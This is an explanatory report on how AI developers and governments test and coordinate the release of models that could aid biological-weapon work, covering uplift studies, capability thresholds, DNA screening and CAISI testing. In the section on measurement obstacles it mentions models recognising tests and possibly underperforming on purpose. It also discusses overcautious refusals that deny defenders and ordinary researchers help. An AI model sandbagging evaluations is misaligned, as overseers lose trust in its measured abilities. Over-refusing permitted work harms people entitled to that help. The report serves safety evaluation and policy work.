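# Coordinating the release of AI models that could help make biological weapons

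## Why the release of a biologically capable model concerns more than its developer

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin used deliberately to cause disease or death. Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can now answer questions, solve laboratory problems and propose designs relevant to making one. The same models help scientists look for drugs and vaccines, so they are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. Coordinating their release means that AI developers, governments and other institutions decide together, or under common rules, whether and when to release a model, with which abilities, and to whom. As of late 2026, the company or university that built a model still makes most of these decisions alone.

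### Uplift, and the kinds of model that may provide it

Biological uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person, beyond the internet and other existing tools, to carry out steps towards a biological weapon. A model that repeats what any search engine finds gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. Researchers therefore run uplift studies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these compare people who have a model with people who have, for instance, only the internet. Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND (2026) treats two further dangers separately: help in getting past the controls on dangerous materials, and help in designing agents that do not occur in nature.

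Biological attacks have been rare partly because the people who want to commit them seldom have the expertise and resources, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears that capable models will close that gap. Early sceptics held that a chatbot could give an attacker no information that a search engine could not. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, replies that typing one question and getting an assembled answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* in September 2026 that there was still no scientific consensus on the level of risk.

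Two kinds of model raise the concern. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A specialised biology model learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and generates new sequences or structures. Universities build many of these models, which are often small. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used two of them, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to compose complete working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises an expert roundtable at which several participants thought that general-purpose models increase the number of people who could attempt something dangerous, while others worried more that specialised tools increase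 what experts could achieve. The distinction between the two kinds is becoming less clear because frontier models can now operate specialised tools for users, though little research exists on how much that helps a novice.

A developer's control over a model also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove its safeguards (the refusals, filters and other measures that stop a model from giving harmful help), and the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded. Frontier models and specialised biology models come in both forms. Google DeepMind limits access to its protein-design model AlphaProteo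 to selected researchers, but most biological AI tools are open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had safeguards of any kind. Another study cited in the report rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

### The choices in a release

A developer with a finished model has six choices, and it can combine several of them.

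| Choice | What it involves | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Specialists measure the model's dangerous abilities before users get it (pre-release evaluation) | The developer, which decides in most cases whether outsiders may test too |
| Delay | The developer holds the model back while it improves safeguards or while defenders prepare | The developer, unless a law or official order binds it |
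| Limit users | Only people whose identity and purpose someone has checked get the sensitive abilities (vetted access) | The developer of a hosted model, sometimes with help from the users' institutions |
| Limit abilities | The developer leaves hazardous data out of training, trains the model to refuse, or filters its answers | The developer; with open weights, only until a user modifies the model |
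| Open fully | The developer publishes the weights | The developer, once; afterwards nobody |
| Withdraw | The developer switches off the model or one of its features | The developer of a hosted model; nobody once the weights are public |

Companies already combine several of these measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test their models with outside specialists and vet users before giving them access to some advanced abilities. Anthropic also limits its models' abilities. In September 2026, The Irish Times reported that the company's leading model, Fable, would route most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, an older and supposedly safer model.

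Governments have limited say over releases, given the stakes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) are public bodies that specialise in testing models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and, according to reports of November 2026, has become CAISSI. The United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing frontier models before release or for stopping a release, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*. Oversight of university models is another gap. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for CAISI to test specialised biology models too, including non-commercial ones.

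### Why one developer's caution is not enough

Most of the harm from a misjudged release would fall on people who never used the model. RAND plans for events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused 7 million confirmed deaths, though this is a deliberately extreme case and not a forecast. A developer collects the revenue from a release but would bear only a small part of such a loss, so even an honest commercial judgement will tend to give the danger too little weight. A much smaller incident would also hurt bystanders. Relman fears that "one screw-up" would destroy the public's remaining trust in science and medicine, including the work of researchers who had nothing to do with it.

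Restraint also achieves less if a competitor offers the same ability soon afterwards. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with added precautions against biological misuse, because none could rule out that its system might help a novice. Since three companies reached that point within a year, none of them is likely to hold a dangerous ability alone for long. The Belfer Center regards voluntary restraint as vulnerable to competitive pressure. That pressure also comes from abroad, and ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes China's AI industry as more open-source and therefore harder to govern through safeguards on models. A delay by one company can still create a defender head start, the time in which those who build defences have an ability before the public or an attacker has it. But a lone developer cannot know how long that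 head start will last, because it depends on what its rivals do.

A developer must also judge the threat without some of the evidence. Governments often classify relevant information, particularly about how other states use AI. Researchers who study weapons work directly, or publish what they find, risk breaching national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, so they test models on harmless stand-in tasks. Even careful testing may not show a company how closely these tasks resemble the steps that hold real attackers back. Officials with access to intelligence can judge this better, but they cannot be certain either because, as Guerra points out, nobody can test a model by having someone build a weapon.

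Companies can see what their users ask, and at Google DeepMind, Dawn Bloxwich's team investigates suspicious activity across the company's models. Governments see little of this unless a company shares it, and no company can see another's accounts. Research from the University of Cambridge in July 2026 found that militants of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The case concerned propaganda, combat and explosives, not biology, but each of the five developers could have seen only its own part of the group's activity.

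### Barriers outside the model

How much a release matters depends on the obstacles that remain between a model's advice and a working weapon. An attacker needs equipment, regulated materials and the practical skill to work out why an experiment failed and fix it, which is hard to learn from textbooks. Models are getting better at this kind of troubleshooting, but in a laboratory trial with 153 novices, described in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, AI help brought no significant uplift. The trial's results appeared in February 2026, and developers have released stronger models since. The Belfer Center judges that the physical barriers still matter but are weakening. A mistaken release may do little damage if those barriers hold, but if they fail, preventing an attack will depend much more on the model's safeguards.

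DNA synthesis screening now gets more attention from policymakers than any other barrier. Screening is a security check on the custom DNA that laboratories routinely order from commercial suppliers. The supplier compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, their institution and the intended use before filling, delaying or refusing the order. Many firms do this voluntarily. Jason Gammack, an executive at one of them, complains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and slows orders, so a competitor that skips it may win the sale. He also warns that checks against known threats will become less reliable as AI helps people design unfamiliar sequences.

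AI developers cannot fix this themselves. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter urging Congress to make screening compulsory. Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by FAI, which co-organised the letter.

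The White House introduced a partial safeguard on 5 November 2026. Its new policy, described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

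The policy does not cover private buyers, though two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could change that. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that specialists who spoke to *Science* welcomed the policy but doubted that NIST would get funding for its new duties, and noted that the rules do not cover machines already in use. US policy also does not bind foreign suppliers, and ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA providers at about 34%. Screening therefore has the same weakness as a single developer's restraint, since one permissive supplier can undo much of what the careful ones achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists worldwide screening among its priorities.

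### What too much caution costs

Limits on a model's help with biology affect people who study disease as well as attackers. Bloxwich points out that the information used to make a weapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. When a company sends most biology questions to an older model, a cancer researcher may get weaker help.

Medical research could benefit from more capable models. Between 1950 and 2012, the number of drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years, and the Belfer Center hopes AI can help reverse this decline. Needless restrictions on models would delay some of that benefit. It is hard to say how much, because a drug proposed by a model must still pass laboratory tests and clinical trials, so delaying a model by a month would not necessarily delay a medicine by as long.

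Refusing to help defenders is the more awkward drawback, since it can increase the danger that the refusal is meant to reduce. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis, medical countermeasures and tracing the source of an attack. A public-health laboratory cannot do that work well if models refuse its requests as they would an anonymous user's. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up medical research while keeping AI from helping anyone to build a weapon. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Vetted access follows similar reasoning, and Amodei expects it to build on pharmaceutical companies' existing protocols for handling dangerous material.

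### One model's path from first test to withdrawal

Suppose a company trains a hosted frontier model that is better at biology than its predecessors. Its staff first test the model against a capability threshold, a level of ability stated in advance at which stronger safeguards or limits on release apply. The scores are close to the threshold. The company cannot rule out serious uplift, so it postpones the launch and gives CAISI and UK AISI access. Their testers look for abilities that the company missed and test the safeguards. The company then publishes a summary and sends the sensitive details through a protected channel, because some true findings are information hazards, meaning that spreading them would create a risk.

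The company then releases the model in stages. Vaccine developers and public-health laboratories get the full model first, giving defenders a head start. Other institutions get access once the company has checked who they are and why they want the model. The public gets a version that declines the most sensitive biology requests. Between stages the company reviews how people have used the model and whether the safeguards have held.

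Some months later, the company's monitoring team finds an account that has been getting help the model should have refused. The company closes the account, alerts the authorities and warns other developers, who search their own records for the same user. If engineers can repair the fault quickly, the company may suspend only the biology features. Otherwise, it takes the whole model offline and moves its customers to an older one. It can take the model offline only because the weights never left its control.

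## Deciding when a model is dangerous: tests, evidence and thresholds

However developers coordinate releases, someone has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to delay, limit to vetted users or switch off. Companies mostly base this decision on capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses the term "enabling capability thresholds" for abilities that could make extreme harm possible if a company released the model without extra safeguards. Its members set out their safety measures in public frameworks after the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit.

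Developers can use a threshold to coordinate only if they define it in roughly the same way and can tell when a model has crossed it. They now define their thresholds differently, and the evidence on whether a model has crossed one is limited.

### The developers' thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the abilities of the company's models to the safeguards they need, sets two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers existing kinds of weapon. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of online notes on the policy, a model meets this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree. The model must help them both to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and to deploy them, with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

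Anthropic (2026) revised its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, on 26 May 2026. The old version described help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* quotes the new version from the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.8. The threshold now covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to new weapons with catastrophic potential. With such a model, a well-resourced team could get from design to dissemination without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and believes that its earlier arguments for placing models below CB-2 still hold. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, points out that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

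OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can give novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI judges whether assistance is counterfactual by comparing it with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Critical if it could "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or if, once connected to tools and laboratory equipment, it could engineer or produce a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved.

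OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High level. If a model reaches Critical, the company must stop developing it further until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a single level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if, in a set of reference scenarios, it would give people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale.

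OpenAI and Anthropic both place leading models above their lower threshold and below their upper one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) has separate groups of tests for High and Critical biological abilities. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI put both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, at High. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. It later found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 met CB-1 but fell short of CB-2, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*, but still introduced protective measures for both kinds of danger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all taken extra precautions since 2025.

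### Where the definitions fail to match

CB-1 resembles High and CB-2 resembles Critical, but the same model could still be classified differently under the two schemes. Four imaginary models show how this could happen.

| What the model can do | Under Anthropic's wording | Under OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Helps a novice make a known agent but not deploy it | Arguably below CB-1, which includes deployment | High |
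| Gives a novice much more help than the tools of 2021, but little more than last year's models | Unclear, because the definition of CB-1 names no baseline year | High, if the help is enough to create the threat |
| Runs an automated laboratory that makes a known, regulated agent with no human involved | Not CB-2, which concerns new weapons | Critical |
| Replaces a world-leading specialist for a well-resourced team developing a catastrophic new agent | CB-2 | Probably Critical |

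The choice of baseline greatly affects the result. If a company compares each new model only with the one before, every model can appear to add little even while the total help grows. OpenAI's fixed baseline avoids this problem but makes the threshold harder to test, since a control group in 2026 has access to the internet of 2026 rather than that of the baseline year.

Even within OpenAI the categories vary. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical dangers together and leaves nuclear dangers for further research, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers in one category. If governments and companies agreed to vet users "once a model crosses the biological threshold", the rule would take effect at a different point for each company.

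### What models can do in tests

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the best-known measure of practical biological knowledge, has 322 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. In 2025, SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen leading experts, who averaged 22%. By spring 2026, the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own, which Hindustan Times says is on a par with teams of top virologists.

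A low score on such a test would be good evidence that a model makes a poor laboratory adviser, but a high score is harder to interpret because the questions come from people who know which details matter. A novice has to notice the problem, describe it properly and recognise a bad answer.

Chen Bo Calvin Zhang, then at the AI company Scale AI, and colleagues reported an uplift study of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in a February 2026 paper that Hindustan Times describes. Novices worked on biology tasks at a computer, some with models and some without, and those with models were about four times as accurate. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI help scored 28%, above the experts' average but well below what the latest models score alone. Differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but the gap also suggests that novices don't use models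 as effectively as they could, so a model's own score can overstate how much it helps an inexperienced user.

### The laboratory trial

Computer tasks leave out the physical work. Only one published randomised trial has tested novices in a real laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran it in 2025 with 153 participants, and Hong and colleagues reported the results. One randomly assigned group could use the AI models of mid-2025, and the other had the internet without them. Both groups attempted a series of tasks that together resemble producing a virus, using a harmless agent.

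Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, or 5.2%. In the internet group five did, or 6.6%.

Nine completions are too few to show much. One more success in the AI group would have tied the two groups at five each. A standard 95% interval calculated from these counts puts the AI group's chance of success between about a fifth of the internet group's chance and nearly three times it. The trial could also easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the chance of finishing, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would show a significant difference less than a third of the time. Detecting such an effect four times out of five would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part.

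More people succeeded at individual tasks, so those results are more informative. Hong and colleagues pooled them and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, had no effect, or more than doubled it. The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

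The trial therefore neither establishes nor rules out a moderate effect. It is stronger evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, because about 95% of participants with AI help did not finish.

The reasons for failure matter for predicting what later models will do. Joe Torres, who co-wrote the study, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants who relied heavily on their chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly, and both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. This suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier.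 The result is less reassuring than it first appears because developers can make the next model's advice more accurate, even though they cannot give users that skill. Torres thinks that newer models already make fewer errors of one important kind.

By October 2026, no one had reported results from a laboratory trial in which novices used 2026 models. Active Site planned to publish a follow-up before the end of the year. During the six months it took to publish the first trial, developers released four new frontier models with better biological abilities, so the follow-up may also describe models that are no longer the strongest.

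Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a London think tank, thinks people with an advanced biology degree are more likely than novices to gain uplift from a model. Anthropic found that its Mythos and Opus models helped PhD-level scientists work much faster and write better protocols for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. But every one of those protocols contained a critical error that would have made the experiment fail, and it is hard to say how many such errors an expert would catch and fix in the laboratory.

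### The case for precaution

OpenAI and Anthropic have both taken precautions before they had proof that a model was dangerous. *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's safety documentation for a 2025 product that could browse the web and run code, treated the product as High in biology while acknowledging that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 that year without being sure that the model had crossed the company's threshold for them.

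The main argument for this approach is that wrongly restricting a model does much less harm than wrongly releasing one. If a company restricts a harmless hosted model, some scientists get worse answers for a few months and the company can then relax the limits, whereas the harm from releasing a dangerous model may be permanent. The evidence that would settle whether a model is dangerous also comes late, because a laboratory trial takes longer than the gap between models. Some of that evidence may never be available, because the most direct test would be illegal and dangerous.

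gentic.news adds that poor measurement biases decisions towards "not crossed". A company that waits for proof will keep reaching that verdict when no available test can supply proof, whether or not the model is dangerous. The article's proposed remedy is a set of intermediate warning levels, so that incomplete evidence would count in favour of caution. This objection applies most strongly to CB-2 and Critical. Companies already act on doubt at the lower thresholds, but at the upper ones they still conclude that their models fall short, with less evidence from experiments to go on.

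### The case for scepticism

Sceptics reply that making a weapon takes far more than good answers from a model. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, says that getting from genetic material to a working virus is much harder than it sounds. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, argues that the people who most need a model's help are the least able to tell when its advice is bad.

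Anthropic's own evaluators similarly found that when experts proposed an unworkable idea, the models often encouraged them and elaborated on it. In another exercise, biology experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic agent, and evaluators found flaws in even the best plans. One noted that Mythos had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure".

A lack of expertise may not be the main constraint on biological attacks. According to Transformer, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says that having the skills does not necessarily make someone want to use a biological weapon.

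A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks accepts that chatbots made no difference to overall success in the laboratory trial but worries about specialised biology models. He writes that in 2022 about one in a thousand computer-designed proteins bound to its target as intended, and that by 2025 the best methods succeeded about half the time. That puts useful design work within reach of a small team, though a trained technician still has to carry it out. If he is right, thresholds that apply only to frontier models will miss part of the danger.

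The sceptics have the stronger argument about novices using the models of mid-2025. Their evidence is much less useful for deciding what to do with the next model, because the most avoidable cause of failure in the trial was wrong advice, which developers are working to reduce. It is therefore reasonable for a company to take precautions at the lower threshold for a hosted model, as long as it reviews its restrictions when better evidence becomes available. The sceptics' findings are also a reason to keep those restrictions narrow, since companies can't tell much from test scores alone about how much danger broad ones would prevent.

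### Proposals for common tests

If developers used the same tests in the same way, a government or a rival could at least compare their results. SecureBio has proposed two tools. Its *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes the first, the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several benchmarks, from laboratory troubleshooting to writing code for laboratory machines, into a single score. Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next.

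A single number makes a sudden jump easy to spot, but it cannot show where danger begins. SecureBio itself expects biological risk to emerge along a spectrum rather than at one clear line. Nobody has yet shown how many points on the index correspond to a given increase in a novice's chance of success in the lab.

The second tool, BioTIER, measures safeguards. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts, written by specialists with PhD-level expertise and sorted into three tiers. The highest-risk tier covers topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. The middle tier covers risky research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and the lowest covers ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. One score measures how often a model refuses prompts from the upper two tiers, as it should for a general user. The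 other measures how often it answers prompts from the lowest tier, so a model can't do well on both by refusing everything.

A model's BioTIER results can also change after release. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of ordinary questions on 29 October 2026 and 56.7% on 5 November, while still refusing nearly all the hazardous ones. xAI's Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of hazardous prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. SecureBio attributes both changes to adjustments to the filters around the models. A test on release day would have missed these shifts, so any common standard needs repeated testing.

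SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests for every model it buys or deploys, and to give developers some protection from lawsuits if they submit their models and fix the problems testers find. A Virginia legislative commission is studying a voluntary scheme in which expert bodies would check models against safety benchmarks and award a seal of approval. Whoever runs official tests would face the same technical problems.

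### Obstacles to measuring danger

Refusals are the most immediate problem, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no extra training, and differs only in which questions it answers and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while Rosalind refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. Someone comparing only the scores would wrongly conclude that Rosalind had much more of this knowledge.

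OpenAI corrects for refusals by counting each one as a correct answer. This raises Rosalind's score to 85.0%, above the 80% that the company treats as an indication of High capability. With this adjustment, the model passes the threshold on three of the four tests for High. The correction is deliberately cautious, but it assumes that the model would have correctly answered every question it refused.

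A better solution is for the developer to give testers a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers got access on 26 October and delivered their final report on 13 November, four days before release. They found mixed changes in ability and no distinct step up from earlier models. They also tested versions with different safeguards. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders. Versions with full safeguards always refused these requests, so testing only the finished product would not have shown that one layer of protection was weak. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request.

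Small differences in test conditions can also distort comparisons. OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a SecureBio test called World Class Bio from 61.6% to 59.2% because testers had let Astra, but not the comparison models, search the web. Even an error this small could change the decision if a score is near a threshold.

Test designers also have to keep many of their questions secret. If a question leaks into training data, a model may remember the answer, and some questions are themselves information hazards. For Bio-Probe, one of its new tests, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked models to predict which hypotheses the experiments would support. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of another exercise, in which two leading pandemic scientists tried to draw dangerous new ideas out of a model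 without safeguards. OpenAI published their verdict that the model "shows weakness" at this kind of invention, but withheld the details. Such secrecy is justified, but outsiders have to take the result on trust. A common testing body could help by holding secret questions and putting them to every company's models.

Tests also stop being informative once models do well on them. The Virology Capabilities Test still has room for higher scores, but evaluators learn little from comparing models with individual experts, because models now score more than twice as high. The results of newer tests are uncertain too. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator thezvi notes that the same OpenAI document shows slightly lower results on the High tests and small net progress on the Critical ones. thezvi doubts that the models deserve a Critical rating but is not certain, partly because a model that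 recognises a test might deliberately underperform. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should use methods that overcome underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

The hardest problem may be that people increasingly use models with other tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a frontier model and a specialised biology model may together do things that neither can do alone. It cites RAND research which found that AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, can already choose and operate some biological tools. The Forum wants evaluators to test such combinations, including whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. There are very many possible combinations, and a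 new tool can make an old test result obsolete even if the model hasn't changed.

OpenAI's definition of Critical includes a model connected to equipment, so a test of the model alone cannot rule out that level. For GPT-6.2 Astra, Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated multi-week laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out unaided. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet set a score on this test that would indicate concerning uplift.

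## Government testing before release

A company that tests its own model also decides what the results mean, and it loses revenue if they are bad enough to delay a launch. Government testers don't have that financial stake, and they can also consult intelligence about real attackers and run the same tests on rival companies' models. In the United States, however, they can test only the models that companies agree to share, and the companies decide what to do about the results.

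The main American testing body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that its main work is largely unchanged, and that it still makes voluntary agreements with developers, tests their models and coordinates with other agencies. The Commerce Department said CAISI should help companies develop voluntary standards in areas including biosecurity, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

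### From agreement to decision

CAISI has no general power to demand a model, so an evaluation starts with an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in 2024, and CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent institute, NIST, says the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. NIST did not announce a minimum testing period or any requirement for a company to resubmit a model after changing it.

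The developer then gives CAISI access. Testers need the version that the company intends to sell, because an attacker would face its safeguards. They also need a version with reduced or removed safeguards, because refusals can hide what a model knows. NIST says developers "frequently" supply this second version, so some evaluations may have gone without it and given officials an incomplete picture.

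Much of the testing can take place on ordinary, unclassified computers. CAISI has begun to develop question sets with outside partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes the first result of its work with Scale AI, a test called DualChem with 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered questions even when they recognised them as dual-use. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, argues that governments need tests of their own because models learn the widely distributed ones. His argument applies equally to biology.

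Other tests have to be secret. A question about how a weapons programme failed, for example, could reveal what the government knows about that programme. CAISI's agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from across government can take part. These specialists also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security. Classified testing could be especially useful in biology, where companies lack much of the evidence about real attackers.

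CAISI then tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to launch as planned, strengthen the safeguards, restrict the model to vetted users or hold it back. NIST describes the intended effect as "voluntary product improvements". By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that the companies had not released. A bad result may not have kept any of those models off the market, since companies also hold models back for commercial reasons or because they haven't finished them.

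### What officials can do with a bad result

Suppose CAISI finds, a week before launch, that a model would help a novice far more than its developer believed. Officials can show the company the evidence and ask for a delay. They can also brief the health, defence and intelligence agencies to give them time to prepare, and test the model again once the company has made changes. The agreements do not let officials order changes or forbid the launch. That power would have to come from a law.

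Government testers' influence depends on persuasion. A company that ignored a serious warning would risk its reputation and perhaps its government contracts, which is a deterrent for a large firm. But its reputation would suffer only if others found out, so the company would risk much less if officials kept the warning secret.

Because the testers cannot block a product, companies have less reason to hide things from them and may be more willing to hand over a model without safeguards. When President Trump gave security agencies a larger role in testing in June 2026, analysts quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* thought companies might worry that officials would judge their models risky and slow them down. Voluntary testing suits developers that want help finding faults, but it offers little protection against those that would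 rather not know about them or have signed no agreement.

UK AISI similarly tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, and it can advise against a release but has no power to stop one. The two bodies differ more in their resources.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump's June order created a second route for testing models before release. Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set it up within 60 days.

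Their first task was to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". A model above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

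The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

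The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could give the government a week and still take part. The period comes before release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. The order prevents officials from using this section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The White House repeated that limit in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

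| | CAISI's agreements | The June order |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests or decides | CAISI, with specialists from other agencies | Security agencies design the tests and the NSA director designates models |
| Abilities that count | Those that matter to national security, including biology | Advanced cyber abilities only |
| Government access before release | Yes, for a period that NIST has not announced | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
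| Power to block a release | None | None |

Under the order, only cyber ability can make a model "covered"; biological ability does not count. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking may also be good at biology, so the government could get early access to some biologically capable models, but the order does not instruct anyone to test their biology. A specialised model that designs proteins or genomes but cannot hack would almost certainly never qualify, however dangerous its designs.

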